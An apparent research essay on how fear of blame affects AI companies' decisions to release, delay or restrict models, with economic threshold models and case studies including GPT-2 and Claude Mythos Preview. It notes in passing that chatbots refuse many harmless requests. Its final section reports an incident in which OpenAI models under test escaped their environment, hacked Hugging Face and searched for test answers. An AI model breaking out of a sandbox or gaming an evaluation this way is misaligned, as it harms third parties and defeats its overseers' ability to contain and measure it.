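Research on cyberattacks has a longer history and shows how easily these estimates can mislead. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) used news of cyber incidents at 119 North American firms from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal stock return over three days was −0.89 percent. By the usual calculation, this loss was highly unlikely to be due to chance, consistent with most earlier research.

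They then corrected two problems with that calculation. Share prices swing more widely around an incident than at other times, so a large fall is less surprising than it seems. Firms that suffer cyberattacks also tend to resemble one another, and their shares often move together, so 100 incidents provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. After both corrections, the best estimate was still an average loss of 0.89 percent, but it was no longer statistically significant.

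Data breaches did have a detectable cost, lowering a company's value by 1.3 percent on average, or about $1.9 billion. Incidents at health companies lowered it by 5.21 percent, or about $1.2 billion. Celeny and colleagues found no significant effect for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, possibly because ransomware mainly harms the company, while a data breach harms customers, who can complain or sue. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, most will barely affect a company's value, but a few will lower it substantially.

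A three-day window can also miss slower damage. Celeny and colleagues cite research in which breached firms had lower credit ratings or slower sales growth, and banks lost deposits. It is also unclear whether a good reputation protects a company or exposes it to larger losses. *The impact of ESG disasters on Green and Brown firms*, a study of environmental and social scandals, gives two reasons why well-regarded firms might lose more: the news contradicts what people believed about them, and more of their shareholders care about good conduct. Eiser and White's work gives a reason to expect the opposite, since people often explain away bad news about an organization they trust.

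Investors may pay more attention to new rules than to accidents. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to measure four types of AI-risk news, then tests whether shares more sensitive to each type earned higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for the risk. Only the type labeled misinformation reliably showed this pattern, and its peaks mostly coincided with news about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act. Accidents may still harm the companies involved. The people who work at a company can't ignore a disaster there the way an investor with shares in many companies can.

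### Which harms companies report to investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission therefore give some indication of which harms they expect to pay for. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as such a risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Andrew Jones of The Conference Board, a business research group, told Carrier Management (2025) that companies were worried about AI's effect on "their reputation, security, and compliance".

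Allmendinger and colleagues checked these reports against 1,901 AI incidents. For each incident, they looked for any mention of that type of harm in the reports that the company involved had filed before and after it. In half of the cases, neither report mentioned it. Companies reported the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

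In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search system cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, which threatened their income and press freedom. Reports from Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned about the type of harm in the chatbot incident both before and after it happened, but never mentioned the type of harm done to the Turkish outlets, although that harm may well have affected more people.

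Reputational asymmetry predicts roughly this pattern, since companies should worry most about harms that people can trace to them. It also fits the differences by number of victims. Reports missed the type of harm in 41 percent of incidents that hurt individuals or organizations, 53 percent of those that hurt groups, and 78 percent of those that hurt society as a whole. But legal liability predicts the pattern equally well, because a single student can sue Google, while no single person has a claim for damage to public debate.

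A company may also have other reasons for not mentioning an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies reported but not what the incidents cost them, and an incident that would ruin a startup may be too small for Alphabet to mention. They also set a low bar for companies, because a general sentence about AI errors could count as a warning. The research leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

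Companies rarely changed their reports after an incident, and only 1 percent of incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention the incident. When companies changed their products, the pressure came from outside. Cruise recalled its software after regulators intervened, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

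### From the company to its staff

A cost to the company doesn't affect everyone inside it equally. Suppose a company is considering 20 features, each with a 95 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 5 percent chance of losing $100 million. Each is worth $4.5 million on average, so the company should launch all 20 and expect about one failure. But the manager of each feature may get a bonus worth only a tiny part of the $10 million if it succeeds, and may lose their job if it fails. Because the manager can't spread that risk over 20 features as the company can, they may reasonably prefer to drop a feature that the company would want to launch.

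Political scientists have studied this kind of self-protection among politicians and officials. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. In Weaver's words, "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." Politicians therefore keep difficult issues off the agenda, find scapegoats or pass decisions to someone else. They may even give up the power to decide when using it could win them credit.

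Christopher Hood later extended the theory from elected politicians to public agencies and other organizations. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) describes two of the strategies he identified. Officials use policy strategies when they choose rules and routines that leave them less exposed to blame, and agency strategies when they share responsibility with others or hand it over entirely. For example, officials who decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early often rely on a commission of experts to back up their decision.

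Hinterleitner and Sager focus mainly on timing. Before anything has gone wrong, an official can try to make a scandal less likely, or can prepare for one by bringing in other people who would share the blame. Once a scandal has broken, the official can only defend the decision, blame someone else or accept the blame. They add that officials respond to the threat they perceive, which may be larger or smaller than the real one. Officials can avoid blame in advance only if they have enough information to see the problem coming and enough authority to act on it.

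An AI company may withhold a product to avoid blame, or apologize and rush out a software update to manage blame after an incident. These strategies may partly replace each other. A company with good lawyers and a skilled press office might take more risks because it expects to handle a scandal well. A middle manager has neither, so has more reason to prevent the scandal.

It is hard to prove from the outside that an organization is trying to avoid blame. Sending a new model through a safety committee, the legal department and the press office spreads the blame if something goes wrong, but it also gives three groups a chance to spot a real danger. *On credit and blame* (2017) argues that researchers use "blame" and "credit" in different and often unclear ways. It also argues that they should study blame from the public's side and as part of how governments make their actions legitimate, not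 only as a calculation by officials protecting themselves.

### Drug regulators, doctors and companies with competitors

Drug approval is the clearest comparison outside AI. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that turns out to be harmful, or reject or delay one that would have helped. Eiser and White discuss such errors using signal detection theory, which came from experiments on whether people notice a faint light. In this theory's terms, approving the harmful drug is a miss, because the regulator failed to detect a danger, and rejecting or delaying the useful one is a false alarm.

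Eiser and White expect correct judgments to raise public trust and errors generally to lower it, although they identify one type of error that raises it. For trust to change in either direction, the public has to learn whether the judgment was correct. When a regulator approves a drug, millions of patients take it, so the public will probably learn of any serious harm. Few people take a rejected drug, so the public may never learn if the rejection was a false alarm. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more trial.

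The harm that caution prevents is sometimes visible elsewhere. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in other countries. Thousands of children in those countries were then born with severe malformations because their mothers had taken it. Kelsey received public credit, including a medal from President Kennedy, because people could see from those countries what she had prevented. The benefits that caution delays can become visible too. In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which treatments they were waiting for and could speak for themselves about the harm of delay.

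Doctors make similar choices about individual patients. In defensive medicine, a doctor orders a test or avoids a risky procedure mainly to protect against a lawsuit. Here too, the motive is hard to isolate, since an extra scan might both protect the doctor and help the patient. The patient or insurer usually pays for the scan, and a patient the doctor turns away has to find another doctor.

AI companies face the same two errors, and their staff also stand to lose more from a visible harm than from an unnoticed delay. But unlike a drug regulator, an AI company earns money from a release and may lose customers to competitors by waiting. Its managers may also own shares in the company or receive bonuses for a successful launch. These incentives should make an AI company less cautious than a regulator facing the same public, unless its executives expect a scandal to cost them more than a launch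 would earn.

Competition also changes what the public can find out, because an AI company can hide a false alarm only as long as its competitors make the same choice. American patients have few legal ways to get a drug the FDA rejects, but if Google withholds a chatbot, people can use one from OpenAI. They lose less from Google's caution, and they can see what Google could have offered them. The countries that approved thalidomide showed that Kelsey was right to keep it off the American market, whereas ChatGPT showed how many people wanted the kind of product Google had held back with LaMDA.

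### DeepMind's publication rules

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is an example of an organization that limited its staff to protect itself. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the new rules included stricter review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

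The accounts give two motives, protecting commercially valuable techniques and protecting Gemini's image. Researchers found it particularly hard to publish work that might reveal such techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. A six-month embargo suits the commercial motive better, because a technique loses much of its value once competitors have had time to discover it themselves. It does less for Gemini's image, although Google might use the time to fix the weakness. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

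Fear of blame can make people less safe when it leads a company to withhold bad news about itself. Google kept LaMDA from the public partly because it might have insulted or misled people, but a paper about Gemini's flaws would more likely have warned them. The embargo on valuable techniques also does harm, in a different way, to other scientists. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release projects like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily under the new rules.

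Unlike most people who miss out on a benefit, DeepMind's researchers knew what they had lost and could leave. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, according to the data company Zeki. Its researchers told Nolan that the publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. Staff also pointed to better pay elsewhere, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and valuable shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so the rules probably explain only part of the decline.

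## How unequal blame changes the decision to release

If a company expects more blame for causing harm than for failing to provide a benefit, it gives the harm more weight and will accept only a lower probability of harm.

### The release threshold

Suppose a release brings a benefit *B* if nothing goes wrong and a loss *H* if something does, and the probability of harm is *p*. The expected value of releasing is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*, while withholding is worth zero. Releasing is therefore better whenever

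*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the release threshold, the highest probability of harm at which a decision-maker would still release. The blame ratio, *k*, is how heavily a unit of harm weighs on the decision-maker compared with a unit of benefit. With this ratio included, the loss becomes *kH* and the threshold becomes *B* / (*B* + *kH*).

If a product has a benefit of *B* = 1 and a harm of *H* = 9, a decision-maker who weighs the two equally releases it when the chance of harm is below 1/10, or 10 percent. A blame ratio of 5 lowers that threshold to 1/46, or about 2.2 percent. If the actual chance of harm is 5 percent, the release is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.50 to society, but a decision-maker with a blame ratio of 5 values it at 0.95 − 2.25 = −1.30 and withholds the product.

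| Blame ratio (*k*) | Release threshold | Value the decision-maker gives a release with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6% | +0.91 |
| 0.5 | 18.2% | +0.73 |
| 1 | 10% | +0.50 |
| 2 | 5.3% | +0.05 |
| 5 | 2.2% | −1.30 |

The same formula applies to the AI feature from the first section, which had a 5 percent chance of an incident. The blame ratio *k* is the share of society's loss that falls on the company divided by the share of society's gain that the company keeps. When the harm was traceable, the company bore 43 percent of the loss and kept 9 percent of the gain, so *k* was about 4.7. When the harm was hard to trace, the company bore 3 percent of the loss, and *k* was about 0.35. The same company's blame ratio can therefore vary widely from one harm to another.

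Doctors use a mirror image of this formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a version that multiplies the harm from treatment by a number for how much the patient minds that harm compared with the disease. If a patient would rather risk another blood clot than a serious bleed caused by the drug, the doctor should respect that preference.

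A blame ratio above 1 could likewise reflect what the public wants. The average participant in Baron and Ritov's vaccination experiment had a ratio of about 2. A company with that ratio might be applying its users' values. A ratio of 5 would be harder to defend in this way.

### Inferring the motive from a decision

The formula multiplies *k* by *H*, so a company with *k* = 5 and *H* = 9 has the same threshold as one with *k* = 1 and *H* = 45. Both withhold the product at a 5 percent risk, the first because it fears blame and the second because it expects a much larger harm. A company with *k* = 1 and *H* = 9 would also withhold it if it put the risk at 12 percent.

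An observer who sees a company withhold a product learns only that *k* × *H*/*B* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 19 when the risk is 5 percent. If the observer also knew that the harm would be nine times the benefit, they could infer that *k* is more than about 2.1. But outsiders rarely know these numbers, and a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

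To separate fear of blame from concern about harm, researchers need cases in which the visibility of a harm changes but the danger does not. Suppose a company offers the same model under its own name and through a partner whose customers never learn who built it. If the customers are similar but the company adds strict limits only to the version under its own name, danger probably doesn't explain the difference. News coverage of a rival's scandal is a weaker test because, besides drawing attention to every company, it may reveal a risk they had missed.

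Researchers can also try to measure the motive separately. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) presented 41 respondents, nearly all practicing physicians, with hypothetical patients who might have a blood clot in the lungs or a relapse of leukemia. For the clot, the researchers kept the probability of disease at 50 percent and varied the treatment's benefit relative to its harm. They also asked the physicians how much they would regret failing to treat a sick patient or treating someone unnecessarily.

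More physicians chose treatment when its benefit was larger relative to its harm, as any threshold model predicts. Thresholds based on regret matched their choices slightly better than thresholds based on expected value, though the difference could be due to chance. A model that combined the two matched their choices best. Unlike the physicians, who had little reason to hide their regret, a company has several reasons to deny that it is protecting its image.

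### Reputation and one-sided exposure

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models employees whose future pay depends on what others conclude about their ability from their current work. Their concern for reputation can help or hurt the employer, depending on how closely what advances their careers matches what earns the firm money. A manager who gains a reputation by launching successful products, for example, has a career reason to release.

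Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) shows how the same concern can produce a bias. In the model, a regulator decides whether to order a review that could lower an electricity company's prices. She wants to decide correctly, but also wants colleagues and future employers to think she is capable. She has imperfect evidence about the company's costs, while the company knows its true costs. The company complains publicly if she is too tough but keeps quiet if she is too generous.

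A capable regulator follows her evidence because she expects her tough decisions to survive scrutiny. A less capable one who cares enough about her reputation will sometimes skip a review that her evidence supports, because nobody will expose that mistake. She can't do this every time, because then any tough decision would mark a regulator as capable, and she would be tempted to make one.

In Leaver's model, the bias arises because outsiders learn about only one type of mistake. It disappears if they learn about every mistake or about none. AI companies face a similar imbalance, because outsiders are more likely to learn about a harmful release than a needlessly withheld product. If the comparison holds, the managers who are least sure of their own judgment should be the most likely to withhold products.

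Leaver tested her model on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in American states. Commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about what their next employer will think, so they should order more reviews when costs are falling. If electricity companies were instead buying favorable decisions, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because corrupt relationships would have more time to develop.

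The results supported the reputational explanation. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review by about 12 percentage points when operating costs were at their lowest, but made no difference when they were at their highest. Each additional year of the term was also associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household. States with longer terms may differ in other ways, which Leaver tried to account for statistically. But a longer term makes reputation less important without making electricity cheaper to produce, and a similar comparison would be very useful for AI companies.

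### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

A large enough harm justifies great caution even when *k* is 1. If *B* = 1 and *H* = 9,999, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Even a company that cared nothing for its image should then withhold a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the harm, since the expected net loss would be nine times the benefit of a successful release. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably for a new technology. Reasonable people may disagree by a factor of 100, so the decision can depend on whose estimate the company uses.

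Irreversible harm calls for extra caution for a separate reason. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a society that decides how widely to use AI in each of two periods. The society doesn't know at first whether the AI is harmful, and wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to show. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful AI also does 10 of damage per period, and both periods count equally. A harmful AI then causes a net loss of 9 per period, as in the example above.

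| Situation | Highest risk at which full release is best | Blame ratio that would give the same threshold in a single period |
|---|---|---|
| One period only | 10% | 1 |
| Two periods, release can be reversed | 18.2% | 0.5 |
| Two periods, release cannot be reversed | 5.3% | 2 |

If society can reverse a release, it can start more boldly, because it can stop after one bad period and continue after a good one. (The formula Gans prints for this case has a sign error that would give 22 percent, but his preceding step gives 18.2 percent.) If it cannot, a harmful AI keeps causing losses in the second period, and at a 10 percent risk the best first step is to release at half scale.

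A decision-maker with no concern for blame could appear to have a blame ratio of 0.5 or 2, depending only on whether it could withdraw the product. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. Greater caution about publishing weights is therefore weak evidence of a reputational motive.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) reach a similar conclusion for an economy with many sectors. In their model, a planner who cares only about the average outcome still introduces a new technology gradually, because some sectors might be unable to stop using it after a disaster. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students.

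Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's capability, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes a short delay matter less relative to the very large gains still to come. This result depends on the damage being large. If a more capable technology were no more harmful, faster improvement would be a reason to adopt it sooner.

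### When a delay is worth its cost

A company may sensibly delay a product that is already worth releasing if it expects to learn something in the meantime. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. The OECD traces the concept to work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry in 1974.

Suppose three months of testing would show for certain whether the earlier product, with *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and a 5 percent risk, is harmful. Releasing it now is worth 0.50. Testing it first, and releasing it only if it is safe, is worth 0.95 minus the cost of the tests and the loss from the delay. A company with a blame ratio of 1 should therefore test if the two total less than 0.45.

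A company with a blame ratio of 5 would not release the product untested, so without the test it gets nothing. It would pay up to 0.95 for the same test. If testing costs 0.30, both companies test, and an observer can't tell them apart. Their choices differ only when testing costs between 0.45 and 0.95. In that range, the company with the ratio of 5 spends more on testing than the test is worth to society, while the other company releases immediately.

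Even a careful decision-maker should sometimes skip testing. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. In the product example, with *k* = 1 and a perfect test that costs 0.30, the company should release without testing if the risk is below 3.3 percent and abandon the product if it is above 70 percent. Real tests miss some problems, which narrows the range between the thresholds.

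Whether a company learns anything by delaying a release depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher, in arguing for postponement, assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI. Gans assumes that harms show up only through use, so a company that waits learns nothing about them. Both assumptions can hold for the same chatbot. Its developer can find many dangerous answers in private testing, but may need real users to discover that some people become dependent on it.

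A limited release is a middle option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models businesses deciding whether to deploy AI fully, wait, or run a pilot. In a pilot, the business pays a small cost to learn how the technology works in its own organization, then deploys it only if that looks profitable. Google's limited release of LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen resembled such a pilot.

The same paper cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a decision made in stages is not automatically an option. It is one only if the company's possible loss is limited and it has a real decision to make later. A company that postpones a product with no test under way and no idea what result would change its mind has not gained much of an option. Such a delay looks more like blame avoidance, although it could also mean the company is short of money or staff.

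Time can also lower the risk itself, but the benefit depends on what people do with it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey considers giving a model to selected defenders a year before the public. If defenders need two years on average to put protections in place and attackers need three months to find an equally useful model, the defenders have an 11 percent chance of finishing in time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that chance.

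An earlier pause is not always better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to do safety research with pausing later. Early research protects more of the development that follows, but it may not apply well to later models. In one version of the comparison, each step up in capability halves the research's value. Later research can be more productive because stronger models can help with it, but waiting leaves people exposed to the earlier dangers.

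### When other people bear the harm

Unequal blame can also lead to too little caution. A company that keeps the revenue from a product while outsiders suffer most of the harm starts with a blame ratio well below 1. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of models that make hacking easier, whose costs fall mainly on victims and institutions rather than on the companies that release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without a person's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm.

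With *B* = 1, *H* = 9 and a blame ratio of 0.1, a company's threshold is about 53 percent. It would release a product with an even chance of causing harm, because it would value the release at 0.50 − 0.45 = +0.05. Society would lose 4.00 on average. If lawsuits and bad press raised the company's ratio to 1, it would make the choice that is best for society. Blame makes the company too cautious only if the ratio rises above 1.

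Companies' reports to investors show how harm to other people can also hurt the company. Allmendinger and colleagues quote one company's warning that its AI tools may harm human rights, privacy or employment, which may lead to "claims, lawsuits, brand or reputational harm, and increased regulatory scrutiny". Without those consequences, the company would have much less financial reason to prevent the harm.

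In this example, society loses 0.50 when a company needlessly withholds the product with a 5 percent risk, an eighth of what it loses when a company releases the one with a 50 percent risk. A society unsure how strongly to blame companies might therefore prefer to err on the side of blame. But if companies face more than eight decisions of the safer type for each of the riskier type, excessive caution does more damage in total. This is especially relevant to refusals, since a chatbot may turn away thousands of harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops.

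Blame does little to correct harms that nobody traces to the company. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the sectors where a technology most damages society may not be the ones where its users lose the most. For instance, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

The threat of legal liability can also deter too much. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. The fall shows that the threat changed what companies did. It does not show whether society was worse off, because some of the abandoned implants might have been dangerous.

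A regulator could limit recklessness more directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes that the regulator cap how fast a company may scale up a technology and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The paper shows that this cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, society does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace itself, because the company must have seen a reason to wait.

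That reassurance depends on the company being no more worried about harm than society is, which here means a blame ratio of 1 or lower. A company with a ratio of 5 might go slowly because it had discovered a danger, or only because it feared being blamed for one. In the second case, its slower pace could leave society worse off.

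## Models withheld, delayed or restricted

Some companies have published their reasons for withholding or delaying a model, and readers can partly check those reasons against later events. The oldest well-documented case is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019.

### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it worried that people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version in November.

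OpenAI was unusually cautious when it initially withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019. It was a small organization with no commercial product to protect, and there had been no recent public scandal over a language model. Google's leaders argued in 2022 that a startup could take risks that Google could not, but OpenAI's earlier caution suggests that having little to lose doesn't always make an organization bold.

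OpenAI did not estimate the forgone benefits. In August, it listed some of the products others had built from the smaller versions, including a code-completion tool and dialogue systems. The full model might have improved these products, but nobody calculated by how much.

Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get publicity. Withholding the model did bring it more attention than most research models receive. But a publicity stunt would not have required the next nine months of work, during which OpenAI arranged for four outside research organizations to study the model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also adopted staged releases for their own systems. They may have shared OpenAI's concern, or simply thought the practice looked responsible.

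The outside research gave OpenAI some reason to think the full model added little risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a 10-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Withholding it was also becoming less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organizations had released larger models.

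After those larger models appeared, OpenAI gave a different reason for keeping to its schedule. It wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The last months of the delay therefore served mainly as practice for more dangerous models. That practice may have been worthwhile, but its benefit had little to do with the danger of GPT-2.

Some of the original dangers remained when OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the full model's writing, but the company considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If 1 in 100 articles were machine-written and a detector were wrong 5 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag about five human-written articles for every machine-written one.

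OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't prove that the delay was a mistake. OpenAI had not yet released the full model when it looked for misuse, so the delay may have prevented some. Misuse is also easy to miss when people can't reliably recognize machine-written text, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

Seeing no misuse of GPT-2 is weaker evidence that it wasn't dangerous if misuse was likely to go unnoticed. Suppose someone first put the chance that GPT-2 was seriously dangerous at 20 percent. If a dangerous GPT-2 had a 50 percent chance of producing misuse that people noticed, seeing none should lower that estimate to about 11 percent. If the chance of noticed misuse was only 10 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent.

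Even a harmless outcome would not show whether the decision was sensible when OpenAI made it. A company that correctly puts the risk of a disaster at 5 percent will see no disaster 95 percent of the time. The replications are better evidence against the delay, because they show that a capable group could have built the model itself.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another large language model until August 2025, though it had planned to do so earlier that summer. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, saying that the research team had made an unexpected advance. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

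That gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious even if it didn't fear blame, especially since people who download the weights can train away a model's refusals. A few weeks of testing are therefore more useful before an open-weight release than before an ordinary one, if the tests can reveal something.

OpenAI's researchers trained its open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do with the weights. Even then, it did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered to the public and had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. OpenAI released two versions of the open-weight model on August 5, less than four weeks after the second postponement.

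Altman did not point to any accident with the model or estimate what developers would lose by waiting, though he acknowledged that they would build useful things with it. Another possible explanation for the delay is competition. The Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of the second postponement, and OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model. The safety tests don't rule this out, but they show that the stated reason was more than an excuse.

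### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the model had made a "leap" in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It cited test results for this claim, not a public accident.

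*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program". The aim is to give defenders a head start, as in the attacker-defender game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Anthropic could therefore provide some of the model's benefit while withholding it from most people.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos. That figure measures its help to the chosen defenders, not the loss to everyone else, for which no public estimate appears to exist. The loss was still unusually visible because it affected major companies and governments with the influence to complain. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that they were "clamoring" for access to Mythos and OpenAI's similar models.

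#### How dangerous the model was

A hacker needs to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a way to take advantage of it. The research group Epoch AI examined these two abilities separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

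Some outsiders had concluded that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI suggests this was because some comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some used tests on which both models already scored close to the maximum.

The British government's AI Security Institute also found, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. However, Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

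The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in that code and raised four false alarms.

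Mythos Preview may still have made the work easier. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said older models needed more detailed instructions to produce results. If so, part of the added risk of a public release came from less skilled attackers, who would not have known what to ask an older model.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that making them widely available would probably force defenders to fix flaws much faster. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. It doesn't show that the restriction should have been as tight as it was, because that also depends on how many defenders outside Glasswing could have used the model well.

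#### Computing cost and marketing

One rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer such a large model to everyone. This is plausible, since Google's chief executive said in the same month that even his company was short of capacity, but the evidence is circumstantial. A company that is only short of capacity can raise its price or limit each customer's use. Anthropic instead chose customers who could use the model for defense, though these included major technology companies, which any AI company would want to serve first.

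Others suspected marketing. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a skeptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The skeptic objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much people had helped it.

The AI Security Institute's tests answer much of the first objection. They can't rule out that Anthropic wanted publicity, because a company can advertise a real danger as easily as an invented one. The marketing explanation is strongest for Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities, because the public evidence doesn't clearly confirm the leap it described. The explanation is much weaker for the restriction as a whole.

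Fear of blame could have contributed too, since news reports of an attack carried out with a public version of Mythos would have named Anthropic. But nothing Anthropic published lets readers separate this motive from concern about the attack itself.

The restriction on this class of model ended in June, about nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This sequence is consistent with Anthropic having needed time to build safeguards, but new computing capacity could also explain it.

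### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's first safety pause followed an accident with an outside victim. In July 2026, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full abilities. The models had no direct internet access in the test environment.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models found unknown flaws in a service they used to install software, got online through it, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. Many of the models were working on problems that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed on an improvised message board.

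Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and it found the connection the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that it was responsible and was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity".

OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

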